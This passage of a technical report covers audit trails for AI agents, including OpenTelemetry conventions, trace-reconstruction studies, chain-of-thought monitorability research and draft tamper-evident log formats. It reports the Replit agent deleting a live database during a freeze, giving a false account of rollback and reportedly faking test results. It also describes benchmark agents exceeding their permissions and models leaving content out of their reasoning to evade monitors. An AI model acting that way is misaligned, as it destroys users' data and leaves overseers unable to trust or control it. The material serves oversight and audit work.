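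For audits, it is better to put the full content in a separate store and only a reference to it in the span. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a set of course notes, lists this among the recommended ways to handle content. The separate store can have stricter access rules and its own retention period, so an engineer can read the trace without seeing the email. The span should also hold a hash of the content, because without the hash someone could replace the stored email and the reference would still lead to a valid file.

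OpenTelemetry allows software to filter or shorten the messages it records, and doesn't appear to require the software to mark where it has done so. In a case like the false police tip, if software cut a witness's message to save space, a genuine tip would look invented. A record for audit should therefore state whether the content is whole, shortened or redacted.

### Sampling

Busy systems produce more spans than their owners want to pay for, so operators often keep only a sample. A sample is usually enough for monitoring. If an agent platform makes 100,000 tool calls a day and 2% of them fail, operators could estimate that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points from a random tenth of the calls.

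For a single disputed call, the same sample leaves a 90% chance that no record exists. The calls that are missing also weaken the evidence from the rest. Imagine an auditor who thinks it equally likely that an agent did or didn't make a certain payment, then searches the sampled log and finds nothing. The probability that the agent made it falls only from 50% to about 47%:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

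If the log reliably kept every call, finding nothing would almost settle the matter.

With several vendors, the effect depends on how they coordinate. If A, B and C each kept a random tenth of their spans independently, all three would have their spans for only one refund in a thousand. The recording flag in `traceparent` lets later services follow the first one's choice to keep or drop the whole trace. The surviving traces are then complete, but a cost-saving setting at A can remove C's spans for a payment.

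Operators can choose what to keep instead of sampling at random. Some choose at the start of a span. For model calls, OpenTelemetry recommends making certain attributes available by then, including the operation, provider, requested model and server address. None of these distinguishes a model call that will lead to a payment from one that will lead to a weather forecast. Other operators wait until the trace is finished and keep it if it was slow or failed. This would have kept the trace of the refund with the time-out, but most likely dropped that of the police tip, which the software could have logged as a success.

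Sampling is optional and not part of the conventions, so operators can choose to keep everything, but the record may still be incomplete. Many operators send their telemetry through OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that gathers, filters and forwards it, and that can discard data when it runs short of memory. *OpenTelemetry Collector*, an engineer's blog post, notes that the worst losses therefore come during the worst incidents. An auditor looking at the gap afterwards has the same difficulty Unizin had with its Caliper feed.

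### Compared with Caliper

The two vocabularies have similar aims, but their owners made different choices:

| | Caliper 1.2 | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An education consortium | An open-source project with elected governance |
| Basic record | An event at one moment | A span with a start, an end and usually a parent |
| Main list of terms | Closed, about eighty actions | Open, with preferred values |
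| Check on products | Certification by profile, repeated yearly | Software that anyone can run |
| Maturity | Published standard | In development, August 2026 |

The rule for operation names falls between Caliper's closed list and xAPI's open one. Software must use a value from the list if one applies, and otherwise may use a custom value. A vendor can therefore record a new kind of operation without waiting for a committee to add it to the list, while all vendors should still record a chat as `chat`.

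This rule does not cover the names that an auditor cares about most. B calls its tool `issue_refund`, while another vendor might choose `pay_customer` and a third might offer a general tool called `run_command` that can pay refunds, delete files and do much else. All three would produce an `execute_tool` span. Like Caliper's "view" events, `execute_tool` covers so many acts that the useful information is elsewhere. An open vocabulary for audit would need terms for the effects of a tool, such as paying, publishing or deleting, and someone would have to assign them to each tool.

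Vendors can advertise support for OpenTelemetry without a certificate like 1EdTech's. The conference talk *Beyond "Supports OpenTelemetry"* notes that people often take such a claim to mean only that a product can export data over OTLP. That covers only transport, so the product could still use its own private names for everything.

Groves examined how 13 tools and libraries applied the AI conventions in May 2026. The ones from Pydantic, Amazon and Microsoft came close to the current version of the conventions. Others had faults that a feature list would not show a buyer. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, so a receiver had to convert token counts to numbers before adding them up. OpenInference and Langfuse converted standard attributes into their own. OpenLIT, which Groves otherwise rated highly, recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of giving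 each its own span, so a count of `execute_tool` spans would be zero however many tools the agent had used.

The ranking is one engineer's opinion, jokingly titled "My Personal Totally Objective Tier List", and some of those libraries may have improved since, but the individual faults are specific enough to check. Groves recommends looking at the raw data and using Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares attributes with the official definitions. Like Caliper's certification, Weaver tests conformance, so it would catch the token count stored as text but not a plausible, false count.

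OpenTelemetry has a large advantage over Caliper because agent makers already use it. Besides Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can export telemetry through it, although they don't all send the same kinds of data. Groves also found agent frameworks emitting OpenTelemetry data directly, which once required a separate library. Caliper's designers had to persuade vendors to add sensors mainly to benefit universities, whereas AI developers want traces for their own debugging.

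### Whether to build an audit vocabulary on it

That adoption is the best argument for extending these conventions instead of starting again. Trace context already solves much of the problem of linking vendors, and opt-in attributes already exist for arguments and results. Additions can also start with one vendor. According to Groves, OpenTelemetry adopted Pydantic AI's extensions for recording evaluations into version 1.38. A field for the effect of a tool call could be added the same way, as could the side-effect flag and approval status that AAIF already advises developers to record. Under a separate audit standard, vendors would have to record the same calls twice, and the history of Caliper and xAPI suggests that many would do the second job badly.

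The first argument against using OpenTelemetry as an audit log is that it was built for monitoring. Monitoring software should never slow down or stop the product it monitors, so when it can't deliver a span, it usually drops the span, whatever fields it contains, and lets the product continue. An audit log of payments may need the opposite rule, that the agent can't pay until the record is safely stored.

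The conventions also have no attributes for the policy in force or the authority behind an action, and that authority is harder to record when one agent delegates to another. Their spans outline the steps of a run but, as Wang notes, don't expose a model's private reasoning. How much of a decision anyone can recover from the spans is a separate question. The spans are also the operator's own account of what its software did, so an auditor may want evidence from someone else.

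A reasonable compromise is to use the same vocabulary for monitoring and auditing but deliver the records separately. The harness would describe each step once, using OpenTelemetry's names and identifiers. One copy would go to the monitoring system, where engineers could sample it and delete it after a month. For actions with outside effects, a second copy would go unsampled to an audit store. These audit records would follow a fixed version of the conventions and refer to the full content, and the store would confirm that each one arrived. This would cost more than ordinary monitoring but far less than keeping every span for years.

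For the kettle refund, the shop would have to put these terms in its contracts with A, B and C before the first customer asked for a refund. C is the most likely to refuse, because most of its customers only want their payments to go through. C also has the only direct record that $80 left the account.

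## Reconstructing agent decisions from six vendors' traces

A trace of the kettle refund outlines what the software did. An auditor also has to establish who authorised the payment, which rule allowed it and why the agent made it. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how much of this a reader could recover from six kinds of trace. Solozobov, an independent researcher, did all the work on the pilot, which dates from May 2026. Solozobov knew of no earlier study that had compared agent traces this way, but had not searched the literature systematically.

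The traces came from six sources:

- Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents
- LangSmith, a monitoring product
- the tool-use messages of Anthropic's Claude
- OpenAI's toolkit for building agents
- OpenTelemetry's AI conventions, as exported by Google's Vertex
- MCP

### Seven properties of a decision

The pilot looked for seven properties in each trace, taken from the schema in Solozobov's *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026). The right-hand column applies them to the refund.

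| Property | What it covers | In the kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What the agent had to work with | The customer's message and the order |
| Policy basis | The rule applied to the action | The refund policy and its version |
| Operator identity | Who was operating the agent | The shop, vendor A or vendor B |
| Authorization envelope | The limits of what the agent could do | For example, refunds of up to $50 |
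| Reasoning trace | The model's deliberation before it acted | Any plan written before the call |
| Output action | What the agent did | The call to C's refund tool |
| Post-condition state | How things stood afterwards | Two payments made, $80 gone |

None of the seven covers missing records. A trace that had lost one of the two payments could score as well as a complete one.

An open-source program, also by Solozobov, did the classifying. It collects the fragments of a trace, such as messages, tool calls and changes to data, and sorts them by time. It then links each tool call to the prompt or plan that led to it, groups the fragments into decisions, and checks whether each decision has the evidence required for each property.

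A property is "fully fillable" if the trace contains complete evidence for it. For example, the program classed the policy basis as fully fillable for the Bedrock trace because the trace includes a safety check that names a policy, "refund-policy-v3", next to the tool call. A property is "partially fillable" if the evidence is split up or incomplete, "structurally unfillable" if the trace has no fragment of the right type, and "opaque" if the evidence exists in principle but outsiders can't inspect it.

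### What the six traces contained

In this table, "none" stands for structurally unfillable. The last column is a real incident that Solozobov reconstructed from public reports.

| Property | Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry / Vertex | MCP | Replit incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Policy basis | Full | Full | None | Full | None | None | None |
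| Operator identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Authorization envelope | Full | Full | Full | Full | None | Full | None |
| Reasoning trace | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Output action | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Post-condition state | Full | None | Full | Full | None | Partial | Partial |
| Score | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

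A full property earns one point, a partial one earns half, and the rest earn nothing. For MCP, the sum is:

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 7 = 42.9%

Every trace recorded the action, but none contained reasoning that the program could use. A trace with the top score of 85.7% therefore supplied everything except usable reasoning.

Two traces with the same score can have different gaps. The LangSmith and Anthropic traces both scored 71.4%, but LangSmith's lacked the state after the action and Anthropic's lacked the rule. An auditor would therefore prefer the Anthropic trace for checking whether the refund had gone through, and the LangSmith trace for checking whether the shop's policy allowed it.

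The three traces with a full policy basis all had an explicit record of the policy attached to the action. This is encouraging for a shared vocabulary, because a standards body can require such a field. OpenTelemetry's low score fits its conventions, which don't require a record of the policy or authority behind an action, although vendors' extensions or a company's own attributes can supply one. MCP's score follows from its recording individual messages between a client and a server rather than the steps of a decision.

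Solozobov also ran the program on an example from his own system, which was designed to keep all this evidence together. The example also scored 85.7%, and the reasoning was again missing. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the example used a scripted stand-in for the model and so had no reasoning to record.

### Hand-written examples and one annotator

The six traces are short examples included with Solozobov's program to show that it can read each format. None came from a deployed agent, and their identifiers, times and tool calls are placeholders. The Anthropic example may lack a policy only because its writer left it out. A real deployment could score higher if its operators recorded more, or lower if they redacted the logs. Solozobov doesn't rank the vendors, and a buyer shouldn't use the scores to choose one.

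With one example per source, nobody can tell how much two Bedrock traces would differ. Solozobov also designed the schema, wrote the program and classified the results without a second annotator. Anyone can regenerate the tables from the published files, but this checks only the arithmetic, not whether "partial" was the right class. The text counts three properties as unfillable in at least one source, while the table has four, a discrepancy a second reader might have caught. Solozobov plans a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces per source.

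The gap common to all six sources needs similar caution because it may result as much from the paper's classification rule as from the traces. The paper defines a reasoning trace to include any plan or rationale that the model writes out, and some products do show such text. Yet the paper also describes "opaque" as the class assigned to model reasoning in every source.

The program also read each trace on its own. For the refund, the shop would need to combine B's trace with C's, because B might hold the permission and C the state of the payments. Together they could fill more properties than either alone if a shared identifier linked them, but the pilot didn't test this.

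### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented changes to live systems.

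When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without authorisation, panicked in response to empty queries and violated an instruction to wait for human approval. It also told him a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback covering database changes. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results, and its wrong answer about the rollback delayed the recovery.

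Solozobov had no access to Replit's logs, so he built a four-part trace from the public record, relying on OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The four parts are Lemkin's prompt, the model's output, the tool call and the deletion. The times are placeholders, so only the order is real. From this trace, the program could establish who was operating the agent and what the agent did, but not which rule applied or what the agent had permission to do.

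Some of these classifications are debatable. The reconstructed tool call contains the command `DROP DATABASE`, but neither the OECD entry nor Nolan's article quotes a command, so they support only the looser claim that the agent deleted the database. The policy basis seems to be marked too harshly, because both sources mention explicit instructions against making changes. A second annotator might have called it partial.

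The OECD entry, whose text is marked as AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin got the data back, so anyone who used that entry to fill in the final state would have got it wrong. The pilot measured whether evidence for a property was present, which is closer to measuring completeness than fidelity.

The public record also does not establish whether the freeze was a technical block that failed or only an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database", and announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically. This suggests that no technical block was in place. A log of the agent's database permissions would have settled the question.

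### Two action types for five frameworks

A much smaller vocabulary can be enough when the auditor already knows the rules. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 210 test tasks, such as processing a refund or reviewing an insurance request, and checked whether they stayed within their permissions. The agents ran in three harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) and in toolkits from OpenAI and Google, and all of these systems keep different records.

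The researchers' software converts all six vendors' traces into two types of action, `tool_call` and `communication`. Claude Code logs a tool call as a `tool_use` and a `tool_result`, Codex as a `function_call` and its output, and OpenClaw as a `toolCall` and a later `toolResult`. The software pairs each call with its result and writes a single `tool_call` with the tool's name, arguments and result. A message between agents becomes a `communication` with a sender, a recipient and the content. If an agent broadcasts a message to four others, the software writes four records.

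Every record also has a time, a sequence number, and the agent's identifier and role. Records from the three harnesses also include the file and line of the original log entry. In the OpenAI and Google toolkits, code wrapped around each tool writes the record directly while the agent runs.

One program could then check every run by the same rules, and recheck it later without rerunning the agent. The program looks for calls to tools the agent should not use, permitted tools applied to the wrong record, messages to the wrong agent, and sensitive information passed to someone who should not have it. For most tasks, the researchers also kept a copy of the final database, so they could check what had changed without relying on the agent's final answer.

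Two action types were enough because the researchers had defined the tools and the rules for using them separately. All the agents used the benchmark's own tools, so a tool name meant the same thing in every log. The researchers had also prepared 11,586 entries, about 55 per task, stating which tools each role needed, didn't need or must not use. The shop's three vendors would have to agree on equivalent definitions and rules before a checker could do the same for the refund.

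Teams of agents broke the rules more than single agents did. On a scale where 1 means no violations, tool use scored 0.91 for single agents and 0.64 for teams. Teams scored higher on contacting only permitted agents (0.84) than on controlling what they shared (0.58).

Agents that were good at finishing tasks also weren't necessarily good at staying within their permissions. In OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks and 0.34 for respecting its limits, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. Newer models have replaced both, so the ranking is out of date. Longer runs had more violations, which is partly to be expected, because an agent that acts more often has more chances to break a rule.

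Another finding is less secure. "Resource access" had the lowest of the three permission scores in all ten combinations of model and harness. This score counts calls to record-handling tools that the agent should not have called at all. It leaves out wrong-record errors, which the researchers logged separately. Yet Liu and colleagues interpret the low scores to mean that agents choose reasonable tools and apply them to the wrong records. The common format did not prevent them from calculating "resource access" in one sense and discussing it in another.

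The conversion also drops model calls, plans and people's approvals, because the format has no action types for them. If an agent considered opening the wrong customer's file and decided against it, the converted trace would not show this. The software also removes the prefix that MCP adds to a tool's name, which makes names match across harnesses. But if two vendors each offered a tool called `refund`, their calls would look alike until an auditor checked the original name, which the software keeps in the record's metadata.

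A run with no tool calls and no final answer triggers a warning because its logs are probably missing, but a run that lost half its logs would not trigger one.

Even without the model's reasoning, the checker could detect that an agent had used a forbidden tool, but it is harder for an auditor to determine why the agent used it.

### Three things that could go in a "reason" field

If a vocabulary added a `reason` field to every tool call, vendors could fill it with a stored explanation or the model's visible reasoning, and a reader might assume that either one was the cause of the action.

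A stored explanation is a statement given as an account of an action, often afterwards. One example is the Replit agent's remark about panicking. When Lemkin questioned the agent, the model composed its answers in new calls, using the conversation so far. It had no recording of the computation that had produced the deletion. By recovering the data, Lemkin discovered that the agent's statement about the rollback was false, but he had no comparable way to test its statement about panic.

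Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It's better evidence of why the model acted than a later explanation is, because it could have influenced the action. But it may omit something that mattered or include steps that made no difference.

A model's output is caused by its training, its context, its settings and often some chance. A log can't contain these causes in full. The closest an auditor can get to identifying them is to rerun the model with one thing changed. For example, an auditor with the complete context from just before the Replit deletion and continued access to the same model might find that it deletes the database in 30 of 100 reruns, but in only 2 of 100 when the empty query results are replaced with normal ones.

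Those invented figures would be good evidence that the empty results contributed, whatever the agent wrote about panic. But they would show how the model tends to behave, and could not prove what happened in the run that deleted Lemkin's data. The test also would not work if the harness had not kept the full context or the provider had retired the model.

Incident reports often give a reason for what an agent did. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an April 2026 deletion that caused a 30-hour outage. The agent combined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with Cursor, another company's coding tool. The AI-generated summary attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". That may be right, but the summary doesn't explain how anyone established it. An investigator would probably need records from both companies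 to check.

### Evidence on visible reasoning

Researchers have mostly studied visible reasoning as a way to catch dangerous behaviour, not as evidence for a later audit. Their results are still relevant to how far an auditor can trust that reasoning.

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) warned that a model's reasoning text could be a fragile source of evidence. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, the text may become a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Rewarding only the final answers could have a similar effect, because the same parts of a model often produce both the reasoning and the answers.

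A few months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed scoring reasoning text on two qualities. Legibility is whether a person can follow it, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The paper separates both from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A model could write clear and complete reasoning for an answer it had reached another way.

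By late 2026 there was evidence that newer models make the problem worse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examined two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Later training by reward, and training on text written by other models, could increase their control over their written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

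The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported much the same from its tests of unreleased models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some weakened faster than AISI had expected. AISI had already warned in May that oversight was likely to erode, in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts.

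*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings of the December tests, says recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but had trouble keeping this up over very long texts. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. A refund agent's reasoning text may be a fair guide to its decisions most of the time, but nobody has established how often.

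*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring of this kind as a chain of five conditions, any of which can fail. Even a complete archive of the reasoning text wouldn't help an auditor much if the reasoning were unfaithful.

The text is still worth keeping because some of it can be strong evidence. If the Replit agent had written "there is a freeze, but I'll run the command anyway" before the deletion, an auditor could be fairly sure that the model had received the instruction. If the text never mentioned the freeze, the auditor could conclude much less, because the model might have missed the instruction or taken it into account without writing about it.

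A vocabulary should therefore keep explanations and visible reasoning in separate fields, and record whether each text came before or after the action and whether it is complete or a summary. Neither field should be called "cause". A general `reason` field should not be compulsory, because a harness could satisfy the rule by asking the model for one sentence after every tool call.

### Rules, approvals and inputs

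Ordinary software can record other facts about a decision much more reliably. In the paper on the schema, Solozobov similarly says that the record can support a full reconstruction of a decision's causes when fixed rules make the decision. For decisions made by a machine-learning model, the schema records the authorisation around the output instead of the model's internal reasoning. At least one existing format for agent actions deliberately omits the reasoning.

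Suppose B's software checks every refund against a rule that allows up to $50 if the order is less than 30 days old. For order 5521, it logs version 7 of the rule, an amount of $40, an order age of 12 days and the result "allowed". An auditor can apply version 7 to the same values and should get the same result. If the result differs, either the log or the software is wrong. An auditor cannot check an explanation such as "I issued the refund because the customer seemed genuine" this way.

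The log can also record who approved what and when. A hash can tie the approval to the exact text of an email or amount of a payment, but the record can't establish that the person read the email before clicking "approve".

The harness can also record exactly what it sent to the model. That record would show whether the freeze instruction reached the Replit agent's model, but not whether it influenced the output.

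An instruction that exists only in a prompt is harder to audit than B's refund rule. No program evaluates "don't change anything during the freeze", so the log can include the instruction as an input but has no result to include. A company that wants evidence that a rule was applied has to enforce the rule in software. In Lemkin's case, a database permission could have blocked changes to live data during the freeze. That would have protected his database and left a refused command in the log.

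## Proposed audit record formats for AI agents

A log is good evidence that an agent's command was refused only if nobody could have added or removed entries afterwards without being detected. Since early 2026, several groups have published record formats for AI agents designed to prevent such undetected changes, and some also include fields for policies and approvals. All of these formats are still drafts, prototypes or previews.

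### The Agent Audit Trail draft

In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a logging format in which each record is a JSON object linked to the one before it. The document is an internet draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif posted it on 29 March 2026 and revised it on 19 August. The revision expires on 19 February 2027.

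Sharif's draft is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual draft with no IETF stream. The August version still has Sharif's surname in its file name, whereas the names of drafts that a working group adopts normally begin with "draft-ietf". The "Standards Track" label on its first page describes what Sharif hopes the draft will become.

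Every record must have twelve fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Place the record in the log | `record_id`, `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` |
| Place it in time | `timestamp`, `session_id`, `record_phase` |
| Identify the agent | `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `trust_level` |
| Describe the action | `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome` |

There are seven action types: `tool_call`, `tool_response`, `decision`, `delegation`, `escalation`, `error` and `lifecycle`. The outcome must be success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated.

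The trust level, from L0 to L4, describes how well someone has verified the agent's identity. An L0 agent has no cryptographic identity, and an L1 agent has a key it signed itself. At L2, an outside authority vouches for the identity. L3 requires both parties to have verified each other, and L4 adds continuous monitoring and a check that nobody has revoked the identity. The name is a little misleading because the level covers only identity, not whether the agent acts correctly, so an L4 agent can still make mistakes such as paying a refund twice.

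Sharif added `record_phase` in August, after people who had built software on the March version pointed out that a log written entirely after the fact could follow the format and still provide no evidence that a policy check had stopped anything. The new field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Records of denied decisions must now be written before the action, as must records authorising any payment by a system that EU law classes as high-risk.

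This is an improvement, but it gives `success` two meanings. Before an action, it means the agent had permission to proceed, and afterwards it means the action worked. An analyst who counted successes without checking the phase could count one refund twice.

Even the draft's own example records the phase incorrectly. A payment agent checks a recipient against a sanctions list, and the record of that call has the phase `pre_execution` but also a duration of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the call finished. The example also puts the £500 being transferred under `cost_estimate`, where a reader could mistake it for a computing bill. Sharif defines that field as the estimated cost of the action, with sub-costs such as computing and tokens.

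To protect privacy, the format bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores hashes of them instead. Operators can keep the originals only in a separate system, and the draft doesn't require them to do so. A hash of the confidential email would be of little use without the email.

### What a hash chain detects

The `prev_hash` field is what links the records:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

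JCS is a set of rules for writing JSON so that two programs given the same data produce the same bytes. SHA-256 turns those bytes into a short digest, which changes completely if one character of the record changes. "Hex" means the digest is written as 64 letters and digits.

Here is a chain of three simplified records, with invented digests cut to four characters:

| Record | Contents | `prev_hash` | Digest of this record |
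|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | none | `a41c` |
| 2 | Agent pays $40 | `a41c` | `7be2` |
| 3 | Session ends | `7be2` | `19d0` |

The log stores the first three columns, and a checker recomputes the last. If someone changes $40 to $30, record 2 gets a new digest, perhaps `c3f9`, which doesn't match the `7be2` in record 3. If someone deletes record 2, record 3 still contains `7be2`, but the record now before it has the digest `a41c`.

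The chain has clear limits:

| Problem | Does checking the chain alone reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits, deletes or reorders earlier records | Yes, if the later links are left alone |
| Someone edits the last record | No |
| Someone cuts off the end of the log | No |
| Someone edits a record and recomputes every later link | No |
| The software wrote $30 when it paid $40 | No |
| The software never recorded the payment | No |

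Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record that gives the number of records. If the closing record is missing, the end of the log may have been cut off, but a crash could also have prevented the record from being written.

The draft lets the agent sign each record with a private key, which makes the chain harder to rebuild because anyone without the key can't produce a valid signature for an altered record. Signatures are optional, though, and offer little protection if the party under suspicion holds the key. In the kettle case, vendor B could alter its record of the refund, recompute the links and sign everything again. For agents at L2 and above, Sharif therefore recommends that a separate component write the records and sign them with its own key.

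The more reliable remedy is an outside anchor, a copy of a recent digest held by someone who can't be made to change it. If B had sent the shop `19d0` at 10:05, B couldn't later produce a different version of the first three records without the shop noticing. The shop would learn nothing about B's other customers from the digest. *Agent Record* (2026), another internet draft, uses "witnesses" as anchors. These are independent parties that check and countersign the log's digests, then publish their countersignatures outside the log keeper's control.

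Hash chains also conflict with requests to erase personal data, because removing a record breaks the next link. Sharif's solution is to replace the record with a tombstone, a stub that keeps the record's identifier, time and original digest. A checker uses the stored digest instead of recomputing it.

The stored digest still matches the next record, but it doesn't cover the tombstone's new contents, including the stated reason for deletion. An operator could therefore delete the record of an embarrassing payment and falsely mark the tombstone as a privacy request. An auditor would still see that a record had existed, and should ask to see the privacy request.

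### Verifiable Agent Conversations

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is an internet draft that defines a common format for the logs agents already produce. Software can translate logs from Claude, Gemini, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor into this format. The draft dates from February 2026 and was revised on 31 August. Like Sharif's draft, it has an author's name in its file name.

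A record covers a whole session and contains five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. It can also list the files and lines that the agent changed, although that part had not yet been tested on real sessions.

The draft keeps tool arguments and results in full, so the record of the refund would contain the $40. Full records are much more useful to an auditor than a log of hashes, but leaking them would be much more dangerous. The draft warns that tool arguments may include passwords and recommends configurable rules for redacting them.

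Nearly every structure in the format is an open map, which accepts additional fields with any value. A translator can therefore keep a vendor's native fields, even those with no equivalent in the format, so the original values are still available if the translation was wrong. An optional field identifies the translating tool and its version. Open edX records similar information for the events it converts.

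The drawback is that logs from different vendors share less meaning. The draft gives `Edit` and `apply_patch` as examples of tool names, and an auditor who searched for file changes under one name would miss those recorded under the other. The draft also deliberately leaves the list of system events open, so one vendor could record `permission-change` and another `access-granted` for the same event, and both logs would be valid. As with OpenTelemetry's `execute_tool`, an auditor can find the tool calls but has to know each vendor's tools to work out what the calls did.

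Few fields are required. A tool call needs only its type, the tool's name and the arguments. The time and the identifier linking the call to its result are optional. Without them, B's two refund calls could appear as identical entries, and an auditor couldn't tell which one had received C's reply.

Some definitions are also ambiguous. A message of type `user` can come from a person or from another agent, so A's instruction to B would look like something the customer had typed. The February version described numeric times as seconds in one place and milliseconds in another. Software that read seconds as milliseconds could date the refund to January 1970. The August version changes the milliseconds reference to seconds.

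Unlike Sharif's chain, signing covers the whole record with one signature, which the software adds when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. Changes made before then leave no trace, so the record of a day-long coding session could be open to undetected changes for hours.

The two sets of slides presented at IETF meetings differ on what the signature proves. The first, an early pitch, promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The later set, *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, states that a signature proves who signed, "not the truth of the contents". The later description is correct and matches the draft.

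### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, designed a format for disputes and measured how it performed. Each action becomes one event with eight fields:

| Field | For B's first refund call |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes a $40 refund |
| Policy evaluation | Version 7 of the refund rule allows it |
| Human approval | None |
| Execution | The exact call sent to C |
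| Effects | No reply within thirty seconds |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents the agent used; live system or test system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation provenance | A's request, and the limits on B's authority |

This format comes closest to giving an auditor what they need to answer the questions about the confidential email. Its approval field records who approved the action, when, and what that person saw on screen. It also records intent separately from execution, so an auditor can see whether software changed the arguments between the model's proposal and the call.

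A recorder that puts everything in one event can't complete the event until it knows the effects, so a crash in the middle of a payment might leave no record. Sharif's format can include a record made before the payment.

The researchers leave the model's reasoning out for three reasons. Reasoning traces vary between providers and versions, so they are too unstable to build a schema on. They can expose private data or trade secrets, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging them. These practical objections would apply even if the reasoning were an accurate account of the decision. Sharif's format includes an optional hash of the reasoning. Birkholz and colleagues keep the text, but the provider sometimes encrypts it, in which case the auditor needs the provider's help to read it.

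Flight Recorder adds two layers to the hash chain. It groups events into batches, normally of 100, and combines their digests in pairs until one remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that one event belongs to a batch, a company has to reveal about seven digests and none of the other events. The recorder then links each batch's digest to the last:

R(t) = H(M(t) ∥ R(t−1))

Here M(t) is the combined digest of batch t, H is the hash function, and ∥ joins two values end to end. The recorder posts only the 32-byte R(t) to a public blockchain, which serves as the outside anchor.

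Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions:

| Tampering | Chain only | With batches | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two rival versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% reflects a single miss, at the final event, among the ten positions the researchers chose. The log's length favored batching, because 10,000 is a multiple of 100 and so the last event fell in a complete batch. A log inspected at a random moment could have up to 99 events that don't yet have that protection. The result for rival versions is the strongest argument for an anchor, since each version is a valid chain on its own.

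Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON logging. The paper describes the totals as what the system "adds", which overstates the overhead. The extra time is trivial next to a tool call that takes a second. At the prices the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

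One test illustrates how much work named fields, which a shared vocabulary would provide, can save. The researchers planted a failure in a log and looked for the policy check on it. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search on the policy field returned only the correct one. For a question about delegation, one of 13 text search matches was correct. The comparison favours the new format, however, because the researchers wrote both the failures and the questions, and a mature audit product would do better than plain text search.

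Most of the evidence comes from simulated agents. The only real traces were 38 events from five coding tasks, used to check speed. One team's software wrote all the records, so the study can't show whether two vendors would fill in "effects" the same way. Completeness is also not one of the study's goals. If B's agent paid through a route that bypassed the recorder, the log would be intact but wouldn't include the payment.

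Most companies probably don't need a public blockchain. The researchers accept that a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for internal audits, and that two firms can use a timestamping service if they agree on one beforehand. The blockchain is for parties without such an agreement, which could easily include the shop and three vendors it chose separately.

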